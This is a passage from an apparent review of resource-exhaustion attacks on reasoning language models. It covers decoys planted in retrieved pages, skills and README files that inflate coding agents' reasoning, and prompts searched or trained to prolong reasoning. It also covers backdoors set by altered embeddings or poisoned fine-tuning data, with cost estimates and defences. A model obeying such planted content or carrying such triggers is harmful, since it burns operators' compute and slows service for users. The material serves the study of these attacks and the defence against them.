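| Claude Code | 225 / 2,495 | 319 / 6,464 | 253 / 5,314 | 622 / 10,545 |
| OpenCode | 722 / 182 | 8,716 / 403 | 7,269 / 1,398 | 9,175 / 389 |

The paper's introduction reports that a decoy in a skill increased OpenCode's reasoning by up to 12.7-fold. The abstract reports up to 17-fold for skills, README files and code together, but none of the averages in the detailed results is that high. The table's baseline is an average over the three kinds of task, so the 17 may come from comparing one kind with its own, lower baseline. For average reasoning tokens, 12.7 is the better-supported figure. On a single blackjack task, reasoning rose 45-fold, from 215 to 9,693 tokens.

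Kumar and colleagues conclude that Claude Code is the most robust of the three agents, since its reasoning rose only 2.8-fold with a poisoned skill. That figure leaves out some of the extra work, because Codex and Claude Code often wrote extra files to solve the decoy, which moved work from reasoning to output. With a poisoned skill, all three agents produced roughly 7,000 to 9,000 more tokens than usual, and providers generally charge the same for reasoning and output tokens. Claude Code does look more robust to decoys in README files and code, where it added fewer tokens than the other two.

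In *SkillBloat*, Zheng and Chen (2026) made coding agents do unnecessary work that looks relevant. Their rewritten skills contain instructions to write longer reports, repeat checks and do additional processing, all presented as good practice, but no puzzle. They tested 50 skills, each with one task, on Codex with two OpenAI models and on Claude Code with two GLM models from Z.ai. They counted all input and output tokens, so their results are not directly comparable with OverThink's.

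The average rise was 5.4-fold to 10.1-fold, depending on the agent and model, and the highest for a single task was 75.9-fold. The cost of one very simple task rose from $0.21 to $5.41. A language model judged that the agents still completed 80% to 92% of the tasks, about as many as with the original skills.

These averages use the highest result from about 20 attempts at each task, which raises them because results vary between runs. The medians, from 4.0 to 6.1, are a better guide to an ordinary task but have the same bias.

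An attack can also drive up the cost of input. *Clawdrain* (2026) describes a malicious skill that draws agents built on the program OpenClaw into a chain of tool calls. The agent sends its growing history back to the model at every turn. If each of T calls adds c tokens to the history, the model reads

c + 2c + … + Tc = cT(T + 1)/2

tokens in total. Ten calls that add 1,000 tokens each come to 55,000 tokens of input, although discounts for repeated text reduce the price.

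### What an attack costs

The added cost of a query is the number of extra tokens times the price per token. Kumar and colleagues use a price of $270 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro, an expensive OpenAI model. At that price, 20,000 extra tokens cost

20,000 × $270 / 1,000,000 = $5.40

However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Pro* page lists an output price of $180, which makes the cost $3.60. The higher price may include a surcharge for very long prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* page describes a surcharge for the standard model that raises the output price by 50% above 272,000 input tokens. The same increase would raise $180 to $270.

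The strongest current models cost less. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, or $75 with long prompts, so the same 20,000 tokens cost $1.00 or $1.50. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $40 per million, which brings the cost to $0.80. The same tokens cost $0.01 with GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model.

Twenty thousand tokens is also more than the general decoy usually added. In o1, it added about 7,000 tokens, which would cost 35 cents at GPT-6 Astra's price. That is trivial for one query, but 10,000 queries that retrieve the same page would cost an extra $3,500. The attacker pays only once, to prepare the decoy.

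An output limit caps the bill, but a low limit can leave the user with no visible answer. OpenAI recommends that developers who are starting out reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output, which leaves room for a decoy that uses 20,000 tokens.

### Newer models

Newer models have not become more resistant to the attack, according to Kumar and colleagues. With the decoy, Claude 3.7 used 1,710 reasoning tokens on FreshQA, and Claude Fable 5 used 3,900, 2.3 times as many. GPT-5 used 3,610, compared with 2,180 for o3-mini, released seven months earlier. The paper reports this second increase as 1.3-fold, but its token counts give about 1.7-fold.

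The trend depends on which model the comparison starts with, since the older o1 used 7,150 tokens, twice as many as GPT-5. Claude 3.7 and Fable 5 also belong to different price classes, and a model that reasons at greater length on every task will use more tokens under attack even if it is no easier to distract.

Prices also rose. Kumar and colleagues report an increase of more than 16-fold from Claude 3.7 to Fable 5, but they seem to have compared the older model's input price ($3 per million tokens) with the newer model's output price ($50). Claude 3.7's output price was $15. At output prices for both models, the cost of reasoning for one attacked query rose 7.6-fold, from about 2.6 cents to 19.5 cents.

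Zheng and Chen's results seem to show the opposite pattern. Their attack had less effect on the more advanced model of each pair, with an average rise of 6.0-fold for GPT-5.5 and 10.1-fold for GPT-5.4 Mini. However, they compared larger models with smaller ones and measured the amplification factor, while Kumar and colleagues compared generations and counted tokens. Both findings may be right, because a stronger model that normally uses more tokens can have a lower amplification factor and still use more tokens when attacked.

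### Compared with an operator's "Wait"

An operator's "Wait" adds more reasoning per inserted token than a decoy does. The general decoy added about 340 tokens to o1's input and some 7,000 to its reasoning, or around 20 per inserted token. In the model that Zavidnyi and colleagues had trained under a token cap, each "Wait" added at least 650 tokens on average. With enough "Waits", Ghosal and colleagues lengthened their smallest model's reasoning on grade-school problems 42-fold, close to OverThink's highest figure on SQuAD. The models and tasks differ, so only the rough sizes are comparable.

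If a model has a fixed chance of stopping after each segment of reasoning, blocking n attempts to stop multiplies the average length by n + 1. A decoy that takes m segments to solve instead adds about m segments, however long the model would otherwise have reasoned. The nearly constant increase in o1's reasoning length fits this. A decoy therefore multiplies reasoning length most on the easiest questions, which normally cost the operator almost nothing.

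Unlike the operator, an attacker can plant a decoy without a host's control over generation. But the operator's method forces the model to continue when it would otherwise stop, while a decoy only gives it a reason to continue. The model can still stop, as DeepSeek-R1 seems to have done with the MuSR stories.

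## Prompts written to prolong reasoning

OverThink's decoys must leave the answer to someone else's question intact. An attacker who is also the user can ignore this constraint because no one needs the answer. This attacker aims to occupy the provider's hardware, which raises the provider's costs and can slow the service for other customers. A customer who pays by the token would be paying for the attack, so these attacks mainly threaten subscriptions and free services.

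### Questions that have no answer

An attacker may not need a clever prompt, because many reasoning models write at great length when a question lacks a fact it needs. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define such a question precisely. Let F(P, Q) be the set of valid answers to question Q given premises P, and let P′ be the same premises with one removed. The removed premise is essential if

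|F(P, Q)| = 1 but |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1

In other words, the question has exactly one answer with the premise, and none or several without it.

The team made 990 such questions. They removed a number or condition from GSM8K and MATH500 problems, paired elementary-school stories with questions from other stories, and generated formulas with undefined variables. The table gives average response lengths in tokens for the GSM8K problems, and how often the model declined to answer or asked for the missing fact.

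| Model | Complete problem | Premise missing | Declined or asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| R1-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which have no reasoning training, wrote slightly less when the premise was missing. The reasoning models in the table wrote 2.4 to 4.4 times as much, and most of them were worse at pointing out the problem. But OpenAI's o1 declined to answer more often than any other model in the study, so reasoning training does not necessarily make a model worse at this.

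The models usually detect that something is wrong. Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o to check every step of the traces for doubts about whether the problem could be solved. Such a doubt appeared in 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's traces, on average at about the second step of 54. The model then reread the question, generated guesses about what the user might have meant, tried an assumption and questioned that too. On the formulas with undefined variables, R1-32B averaged 12,911 tokens.

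The reward may be part of the cause. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded for correct final answers, so a model trained that way gains nothing by saying there is no answer. The team attributes the habit to reinforcement learning that put too little limit on length, and says distillation then spread it. Their evidence for the spread is that an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, after fine-tuning on only 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the undefined formulas, wrote longer responses to GSM8K problems, especially those with a missing premise, and declined to answer less often.

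### A genetic search for broken problems

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Overthink*, generated such questions automatically with a genetic algorithm, a search modelled on breeding and selection. Their software splits ordinary mathematics problems into premises and a final question, then recombines the parts. It can attach one problem's question to another's premises, exchange single premises, delete one or add an unrelated one. It sends the results to the model, keeps those with the highest scores and repeats the process with them. The score rises with the length of the model's reasoning and with the number of words such as "wait" and "but" in it.

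The search needs only ordinary access to the model and about 60 queries. The team ran it against DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Thinking, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The largest amplification factor, 26.1, is for DeepSeek-R1 on competition problems from the MATH dataset. It is the ratio of the longest response under attack (12,206 tokens) to the longest response to an unaltered problem (467). Average length in that run rose by nearly as large a factor, from 355 to 8,817 tokens. But 355 tokens is a very low baseline. In another experiment in the same paper, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,259 tokens on unaltered MATH problems, and Fan and colleagues measured 3,200 on theirs. With a baseline of 1,259, the factor for average length would be 7.

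The team also ran the search ten times from different starting problems. Average length rose about 11-fold on GSM8K and on SVAMP, a set of elementary-school problems, and about 8-fold on MATH. These figures are better to quote than 26.1. Results also varied between models. In the main run on SVAMP, average length rose 14-fold for o3 but only 1.3-fold for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Much of the effect comes from the missing or mismatched premises themselves. Responses in the ten runs were about two to three times as long as responses to Fan and colleagues' hand-made questions. Some of that increase may be due to chance, because the search keeps prompts that happened to produce a long response.

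The prompts look incoherent. In one example, a problem about flowers ends with a question about stationery. The attacker does not need the question to have a correct answer, and Wang and colleagues say that their method does not try to keep the text coherent. A provider could therefore catch many of these prompts by checking whether the question fits the premises.

An attacker can also run the search on a small open model and use the resulting problems against larger ones. Problems evolved on Qwen3-14B made the four larger models' responses 1.7 to 8.1 times as long, according to the paper, although its token counts give 9.3 in one case.

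### Training a model to write the prompts

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, wanted prompts that pass for ordinary puzzles. They argue that a practical attack must meet three requirements:

- Amplification: a short prompt has to cause a long response.
- Stealth: the prompt and the response both have to resemble normal use, so that filters do not flag them.
- Optimisability: the attacker has to be able to test many prompts without the tests becoming slower as the prompts improve.

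They measure amplification as

ratio = (reasoning tokens + output tokens) / input tokens

This ratio divides the response's length by the prompt's, whereas the amplification factor compares the amount of reasoning with and without an attack. The team reports an average ratio of 287 for its shortest prompts, but even without an attack, a 20-token question with a 2,000-token response has a ratio of 100. The ratio also matters less than the team suggests, because a subscriber with a message limit pays nothing extra for a longer prompt, and the provider's cost depends on total tokens.

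The third requirement is the most original. If an attacker tests each prompt by letting the target finish its response, a better prompt takes longer to test. With a total time T, an average response of L tokens and a time c per token, the number of tests is

N = T / (cL)

When the average response grows from 2,000 to 20,000 tokens, the same amount of time allows a tenth as many tests. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the team measured 23 seconds per test for a weak prompt and 191 seconds for a strong one.

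Liu and colleagues avoid this by predicting the length. An open model processes the prompt once without generating any text, and a small network uses the model's internal state at the last token to estimate the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens that would follow. On prompts outside its training data, the network put 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. It was equally accurate for a model other than the one it was trained on. Reinforcement learning can work with such a rough estimate because it depends mainly on how prompts compare with each other.

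The team reports about 0.2 milliseconds per prediction. That probably covers only the small network, since reading the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model takes a few milliseconds even on the eight processors they used. The saving is still very large with that time included.

The attacking model is itself a reasoning model. It first learns to keep its puzzles short. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for variety and for puzzles predicted to produce long reasoning, and penalises it for straying from normal language. Without the reward for variety, it wrote nearly the same puzzle every time, which a provider could easily recognise.

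The table shows average response lengths in tokens for three commercial models and for all ten models in the test, two of which are not reasoning models. It uses the version of the attack with the highest overall average.

| Model | Factual questions | AIME 2024 problems | ReasoningBomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 |
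| Average of ten | 1,158 | 11,926 | 18,759 |

Liu and colleagues describe this as six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary queries. That figure depends on averaging two sets of ordinary queries. The attack produced 16 times as many tokens as the factual questions, but only 4.4 times as many as trick questions that take more thought. It produced 1.6 times as many as AIME problems, which anyone can copy from the internet, and the ratio is about the same for puzzles the attacking model wrote before its training. A subscriber could therefore do most of the damage by asking hard questions.

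This also helps explain why the attack is hard to detect. A filter on prompts and responses flagged 1.6% of the attacks on one model and 1.1% of ordinary AIME problems. A well-made attack prompt resembles a legitimate hard puzzle, so a provider cannot refuse such prompts without also refusing honest customers.

In a simulated server, malicious requests made up 10% of the traffic but took 64% of the computing time, and the number of honest requests served per minute fell by half. The first figure follows from the response lengths. If a fraction f of requests is malicious and each takes k times as long as an honest one, their share of the time is

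share = fk / (fk + 1 − f)

With f = 10% and k = 16, the share is 64%. The honest requests in the simulation were all short factual questions. If they had been as long as responses to the trick questions, k would have been about 4.4 and the share about 33%. The simulated server also handled one request at a time, while commercial servers process many together.

### Searching a closed model by its response length

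The attack in *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for any short string of words that makes a closed model write for a long time. It uses no mathematics problems or puzzles. The researchers presented it at the NDSS security conference in February 2026.

Words are hard to search through because changing one can alter the response completely, so the software searches over short lists of numbers instead. It expands each list into a series of points in an open model's embedding space, where every token has a position, and picks the nearest token to each point. It sends the resulting text to the target and records only the length of the response. It then draws new lists near those that produced the longest responses.

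Nothing in such a procedure favors sensible text. Of the two rival teams, Wang and colleagues describe ThinkTrap's prompts as hard to read, while Liu and colleagues list the attack as stealthy. The first description fits the method better.

Li and colleagues tested eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and cut off every response at 4,096 tokens. They found prompts that reached this limit using searches of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, which cost roughly 2 to 44 cents. They do not compare the responses with ordinary ones, so their results give no amplification factor. The limit is also low for a reasoning model, since DeepSeek-R1 averaged 18,136 tokens on AIME problems in Liu and colleagues' tests.

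Ten thousand tokens was enough on four models, which is puzzling because that budget covers only two full-length responses and part of a third, or a few dozen short ones. The search may have contributed little on those models, and random strings of words might have worked nearly as well. The team compared ThinkTrap with four other attacks but not with random strings.

The prompts did not transfer to most other models. The team wrote a set for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Other Llama models always responded to these prompts with fewer than 800 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen models distilled from it often produced far more. The weakness seems to come from the reasoning traces a model was trained on, rather than from its base model.

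To measure the harm to a service, the team ran the same distilled model on a server with four consumer graphics cards and sent it ten malicious prompts a minute. After about 80 prompts, the cards ran out of memory and many requests failed. This shows that a small, privately run service is vulnerable, but one account sending ten requests a minute would hardly affect a large provider, which spreads its traffic over far more powerful hardware.

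### A suffix that delays the ending

An attacker with the model's weights can target particular tokens. In *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, Si, Li and colleagues (2025) append a short string to an ordinary question. They use the model's gradients to choose the string's tokens, aiming to make the model more likely to reproduce a long sample response, more likely to write words that often open a new line of reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and less likely to produce the end-of-thinking marker or end its response.

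The team tested two distilled DeepSeek models on 50 problems from each of two sets. On GSM8K, reasoning grew from 574 to 1,914 tokens in the Llama-based model and from 169 to 1,531 in the Qwen-based one, and the ninefold figure comes from the latter. The answers after the reasoning became shorter, so the Qwen-based model's whole response, which determines the cost, grew only 3.6-fold.

With the suffix, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 70% to 92% in the Llama-based model and from 82% to 88% in the other. Ringel and colleagues saw a similar gain in the same Llama-based model when they prolonged its reasoning with a trained token. An attack meant to raise the provider's costs can thus give users more accurate answers on easy problems that a model tends to answer too quickly.

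The attack needs a separate search for every question, and suffixes of this kind are usually meaningless strings that a filter can detect. They are also much less effective on other models. Suffixes from the Qwen-based model made o3-mini's responses 2.5 times as long, but DeepSeek-R1's only 1.2 times as long.

### A remark that spoils the answer

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) aimed mainly to make models give wrong answers. Their method, CatAttack, adds a short, irrelevant statement to a math problem. The attacker uses an automated search to find such statements on DeepSeek-V3, a cheaper model without reasoning training, then uses them on DeepSeek-R1 and R1-32B. The same statement works on many problems without a new search.

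The size of the effect is slightly unclear. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* reports an increase of more than 300% in the likelihood of a wrong answer in one place, which would be a factor of four, and "more than 300% likely" in another, which suggests a factor of three. A single remark about cats more than doubled the likelihood. These figures are relative, so if a model normally gets 2% of the problems wrong, tripling that rate means 6%.

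The effect on length is a by-product. According to Safety News' *Outfox AI with a cat*, even when the answer stayed correct, at least 16% of responses doubled in length or more.

Si and colleagues tried the cat remark on their two smaller models and found almost no harm. On GSM8K, the Llama-based model got 14 of 50 problems wrong with the remark and 15 without it. A doubled error rate would have meant 30 wrong answers. Reasoning grew by 16% in that model and 40% in the other. The remark's effect therefore depends on the model, the problems or both.

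*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) gave models problems with distracting information and describes traces in which the model is first distracted, then considers a simpler conclusion, and finally returns to the distraction and gets the answer wrong. These traces suggest how an irrelevant detail can do damage, since in such cases more reasoning gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

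### The attacks compared

| Attack | Access | Search effort | Effect on length | Is the answer still correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Ordinary use | None | 1.7- to 4.4-fold on GSM8K problems | No single correct answer exists |
| Genetic search | Ordinary use | About 60 queries | 8- to 11-fold on average, 26.1 at most | Usually no correct answer exists |
| ReasoningBomb | Ordinary use, plus an open model for training | No queries to the target during training | 16-fold against factual questions, 1.6-fold against AIME | No user's question to answer |
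| ThinkTrap | Ordinary use | 10,000 to 100,000 tokens | Reaches a 4,096-token limit, no factor | No user's question to answer |
| Suffix | The model's weights | A separate search per question | Reasoning 3- to 9-fold, whole response 2.5- to 3.6-fold | Yes, and often more accurate |
| CatAttack | Ordinary use, plus a cheaper model | Search on the cheaper model only | At least doubles in 16% of cases or more | Errors at least triple on some models |

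The factors can't be used to rank the attacks because their baselines differ. A ninefold rise from 169 tokens costs a provider far less than a 1.6-fold rise from 11,926.

### Whether "Wait" does the work

Under most of these attacks, the traces contain more discourse tokens, but longer traces would contain more of them anyway. Dividing Fan and colleagues' word counts by response length corrects for this. These are the rates for DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K problems, per thousand tokens:

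| Word | Complete problem | Premise missing |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| But | 6.0 | 15.2 |
| Alternatively | 1.4 | 5.2 |

All three words became more frequent, with "Wait" increasing the least. "Alternatively" nearly quadrupled, which is consistent with the model repeatedly making new guesses about what the user meant. The unanswerable question causes the increase, and the words mark the model's attempts to deal with it.

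Only the suffix attack directly tries to make such words more likely, and Si and colleagues measured how much this lengthens the reasoning. In the Llama-based model, a suffix optimized to imitate a long sample response produced 1,100 reasoning tokens. Also encouraging "Wait" and similar words raised this to 1,169, while delaying the ending instead raised it to 1,447. Combining all three goals produced 1,914. With random sampling, encouraging the words added nothing unless the suffix also aimed to delay the ending. Encouraging "Wait" therefore seems to lengthen reasoning mainly when the model is also less likely to stop.

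The genetic search instead counts the words to help choose which prompts to keep. Counting them does not make the model write them. Wang and colleagues took some of the words from research on models altered to reason without end. With their full list, the search produced responses 18% to 151% longer than when it scored length alone. The benefit is uncertain because results varied greatly with the weight given to the words. On GSM8K, responses averaged 3,646 tokens with one weighting and 567 with another, compared with 1,535 when the search scored length alone.

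ReasoningBomb and ThinkTrap do not count discourse tokens. ThinkTrap also worked on Llama 3.2, which has no reasoning training, and ReasoningBomb's predictor estimates a trace's length before the model writes anything. Much of what makes a trace long is therefore already present once the model has processed the prompt. Banning "Wait" during an attack would test this further. NoWait's ban cut token use by less than a third on ordinary text problems, and a similar cut under attack would leave most of the extra reasoning in place.

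## Models altered to reason without end on a trigger

Si and colleagues' suffixes prolonged the reasoning, but the models still finished. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from finishing at all. Their Deadlock Attack makes "Wait" or "But" likely after every completed step, so that the model never reaches a conclusion. It uses discourse tokens more directly than any of the prompt attacks, but it needs far more access, because the attacker has to alter the model before someone else deploys it.

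### A vector that makes "Wait" follow every step

Someone who runs a model can replace a token's embedding with any vector (a list of numbers), including one that doesn't correspond to any token. Zhang and colleagues searched for a single vector that, when placed before any problem, would make the model reason without end.

In written-out solutions to a small set of problems, they computed the probability that a word such as "Wait" or "But" would follow each punctuation mark that ended a step. They then adjusted the vector to raise the average of these probabilities, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The objective does not include the answer, the length of the trace or the end-of-thinking marker. But if "Wait" has nearly all the probability wherever the model might stop, the marker has little chance of being chosen.

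The first test used R1-Llama, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on 50 problems from GSM8K. Without the vector, responses averaged 921 tokens, and one reached the 4,000-token limit. With the vector, all 50 reached the limit, so the test cannot show how long they would have become without it.

Ringel and colleagues used almost the same method as Zhang and colleagues. They trained the embedding of a single token and left the rest of the model unchanged. The same Llama model scored higher on GSM8K when Ringel and colleagues rewarded correct answers, but stopped answering when Zhang and colleagues rewarded the word "Wait" itself.

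### The nearest real token does not work

A user can send text but not vectors, so the team replaced the vector with the real token whose embedding was closest. The effect disappeared, and the measure they had optimised returned to about its starting level.

Their explanation is that the vector still works after small changes, but that even the nearest token is too far away. To check this, they found two working vectors in separate searches and tested points on the straight line between them. Points near either end still worked. When they replaced each point, including the two ends, with its nearest token, none worked.

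They then looked for a vector that would still work after being replaced by the nearest token. They added random noise during the search, which should favour vectors that still work when altered. The search succeeded even with noise ten times as large as the typical spread of the model's own embedding values, but the nearest token still failed. They also tried switching to the nearest token at regular intervals and searching onward from there. Each switch undid the progress, and the setbacks did not shrink. Using other measures of distance or a series of ten vectors did not help either.

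The noise result suggests that distance is only part of the problem. Random noise points in all directions, and most of them may have little effect on the model. Moving the vector to a real token may remove the feature that made it effective.

This failure applies to one method, which searches freely among vectors and then converts the result into text. Some string of real tokens might still make a model reason without end. Si and colleagues searched among real tokens from the start, which avoided the conversion, but their suffixes only delayed the answer.

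### Putting the vector into the model

Zhang and colleagues could not express the vector as text, so they chose a token that rarely occurs in ordinary writing and replaced its embedding in the model with the vector. Security researchers call this a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

This makes the attack a supply-chain risk. The attacker publishes the tampered model, perhaps as an improved version of a popular one, and waits for a company to download and deploy it. The attacker can then send requests containing the trigger to the company's service. Each request occupies the hardware until the response reaches its output limit.

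The team tampered with Microsoft's Phi-RM, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano, R1-Llama, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They tested each on GSM8K, the easiest problems in MATH500, and the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro. With the trigger, every response from every model reached the 4,000-token limit. The original models averaged 525 to 1,631 tokens per response on these sets, and at most 14% of their responses reached the limit.

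A further test with two of the models raised the limit to 20,000 tokens. The table compares the original models with the triggered ones.

| Model and test | Responses that reached the limit | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama, GSM8K | 0% → 100% | 709 → 20,000 |
| R1-Llama, AIME 2024 | 16.7% → 100% | 12,367 → 20,000 |
| Phi-RM, GSM8K | 0.6% → 94.0% | 1,098 → 19,357 |
| Phi-RM, AIME 2024 | 13.3% → 93.3% | 12,004 → 19,639 |

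In the published examples, the triggered models mostly repeat "but wait" without working on the problem, so making the word follow every step did not make them recheck anything. Troitskii and colleagues got similar output when they amplified features that favour "wait".

The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes overthinking, in which a model stays on the task and stops normally, from "unbounded drift", in which it loses the task or falls into a loop. Deadlock fits the second description. The survey also cites evidence that once a model starts repeating itself, the probability of further repetition rises quickly, so the vector may only need to start the loop.

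Requests without the trigger should be unaffected, because the model never looks up the altered embedding. In models that reuse the embedding table to compute logits, the change could affect the score of that rare token. On sets of about 50 problems, accuracy shifted by up to 10 points, or five answers. In a larger test of two models on six benchmarks, with 500 samples each, accuracy changed by −2.6 to +2.4 points, which is consistent with chance. An ordinary accuracy test is therefore very unlikely to reveal the tampering, however many questions it includes.

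Measures against ordinary overthinking also failed. Zhang and colleagues asked the models to be concise or to keep each step to a brief draft, and they tried NoThinking, which closes the reasoning section in advance. On GSM8K, every triggered response from all four models still reached the limit. The altered embedding remains in the prompt in all three cases, so it can influence the answer as well as the reasoning. They did not test banning "Wait" and "But", which would directly counter the vector's effect.

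### Long reasoning that still ends in an answer

People soon notice when a service stops answering. *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a less conspicuous backdoor that makes a model reason at great length and then give its usual answer. The attacker adds examples to the data used to fine-tune the model, rather than editing the weights directly.

In each poisoned example, the question contains the trigger. The response begins with a long, fluent passage that sounds relevant but doesn't help solve the problem, followed by the normal reasoning and the correct answer. A language model wrote many candidates for this passage, scored them for relevance and fluency, and used the best ones to guide the next round.

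The table shows the results for the version with the longer passage. The changes in accuracy compare responses with and without the trigger.

| Model | MATH500: reasoning length | MATH500: accuracy | GSM8K: reasoning length | GSM8K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled DeepSeek, 1.5B | 17.6× | −37.1% | 62.6× | −81.7% |
| Distilled DeepSeek, 7B | 14.9× | −8.4% | 63.9× | −5.3% |
| OpenR1-Qwen, 7B | 10.7× | −9.1% | 51.3× | −26.7% |
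| Light-R1, 7B | 16.4× | −23.1% | 57.4× | −85.7% |
| Distilled DeepSeek, 14B | 17.1× | 0% | 54.8× | 0% |
| Distilled DeepSeek, 32B | 12.1× | −7.7% | 59.6× | 0% |

The attack clearly lengthens the reasoning, and the results for the 14-billion-parameter model support the claim that the answers stay correct. But two of the smaller models lost more than 80% of their accuracy on GSM8K, which a user would notice. Several of the accuracy changes are simple fractions, such as −1/13 and −6/7. This suggests that the test sets were small, so even the changes of zero are uncertain.

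Liu and colleagues also built a cruder version, with training examples that repeat the correct reasoning several times. With few repetitions, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's reasoning on GSM8K became 6 to 8 times as long. With more, it became 141 to 204 times as long, far beyond the number of repetitions in the examples, apparently because the model had learned to loop.

On the 14-billion-parameter model, BadThink more than doubled the usual reasoning length in 94% of runs, compared with 20% for an OverThink decoy. The decoy works without tampering with the model, so the comparison mainly shows how much an attacker gains by influencing training.

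The number of triggers can also control how long a model reasons. In *BadReasoner*, Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples with one extra check per trigger, each opening with a phrase such as "Let's double-check". The distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 254 tokens on MATH500 without a trigger, 704 with one and 859 with two. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 61% and then 64%.

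The trigger improved the answers of a model that fine-tuning had already damaged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *BoT*, measured 92.8% for the unaltered model on the same test. Most of the clean reasoning in Yi and colleagues' data was under 500 tokens long, so the model had probably learned to stop too soon, and the trigger restored some of what it had lost. Even the triggered responses were probably shorter than the original model's, since the smaller DeepSeek model that Ghosal and colleagues tested used about three times as many tokens on MATH500.

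### Skipping the reasoning on a trigger

BoT does the reverse of BadThink and makes a model skip its reasoning. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary examples with full reasoning and triggered examples that give the answer without reasoning. In the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the trigger cut the average output from 1,487 tokens to 18. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 25.0% on MATH500 and from 53.3% to 16.7% on AIME 2024. A plain request to answer without thinking never removed the reasoning in four of the five models.

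The effect of problem difficulty is less clear. On mathematics problems sorted by level, the trigger lowered accuracy by 3.2% on the easiest and 82.7% on the hardest. But on a separate set of grade-school problems, accuracy fell from 94.0% to 15.2%, which is hard to reconcile with the small loss on the easiest problems in the first set.

The team's later paper, *To Think or Not to Think*, covers eight models. The trigger worked on 90% to 100% of problems, shortened responses by 75% to 99% and lowered accuracy by 22% to 90% relative to its original value. On MATH500, it shortened the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's responses by 88%. The model lost 28% of its accuracy, compared with 73% in the earlier experiment, probably because it still wrote short solutions in its answers, whereas the earlier version often gave little more than a bare answer.

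### What access to the weights adds

Zhu and colleagues also made models skip their reasoning without altering them. They used the models' weights to search for suffixes of real tokens, which worked on 73% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and test. Suffixes they built on two models worked on 73% to 94% of problems for related models that the search had not used. Ordinary text can therefore make a model skip its reasoning, although Zhang and colleagues could not convert their vector into text that keeps a model reasoning.

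One reason for the difference may be that skipping requires only one success, at the start of the response. Endless reasoning requires the model to pass up every chance to stop. If a sentence has 20 tokens, a trace of 20,000 tokens offers about 1,000 such chances. For 94% of traces to reach that length, the probability p of stopping at each one must satisfy

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.94

which gives p ≈ 0.00006. A self-sustaining loop makes this easier, but something still has to start it.

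Only attackers who could change the weights got that much control from a single token in the prompt. But once the altered model is running, anyone with ordinary access who knows the trigger can use the trigger. The risk falls mainly on organisations that deploy downloaded models. A company that serves its own models is exposed if an insider alters the weights or poisoned examples enter its training data.

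People who download a model usually cannot inspect its training data, code or logs, as *MirageBackdoor* (2026) points out. They also cannot rely on further training to remove a backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean examples failed to remove those planted by Yi and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues. It would probably leave the Deadlock vector in place too, because training normally does not update the embedding of a token that never appears in the data.

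Companies can also scan a model before deploying it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. According to AI News, the scanner detects backdoors but cannot remove them, so a company's main option is to discard a flagged model.

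## Detecting and limiting induced overthinking

Decoys and puzzles can make even an untampered model reason for too long, so discarding tampered models doesn't prevent these attacks. An operator can instead limit the length of the reasoning, monitor the trace as it grows, or screen the input.

### What a cap guarantees

A cap on output tokens bounds the cost of a single call, whatever the attacker writes. If the input has n tokens, the cap is B tokens, and the prices per token are p_in and p_out, then

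cost ≤ n × p_in + B × p_out

At GPT-6 Astra's output price of $50 per million tokens, a cap of 25,000 tokens limits the cost of the output to $1.25.

A cap on overthinking has to limit the computation itself. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow AI systems down, distinguishes caps on what enters a computationally heavy stage from caps on what leaves it. Some object-detection software, for example, discards surplus detections only after processing them all, so its limit saves no computation at that stage. In text generation, each token takes one step of computation, so ending the output also ends the computation. However, a cap on output does not limit the computation needed to read the prompt, and an agent can make many calls, each with its own cap.

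Liu and colleagues varied the cap in their server simulation. The table shows what happened when 10% of the requests were malicious.

| Cap | Computing time taken by the attack | Fall in honest requests served per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 4k | 27.4% | 28.5% |
| 8k | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| 16k | 57.2% | 44.7% |
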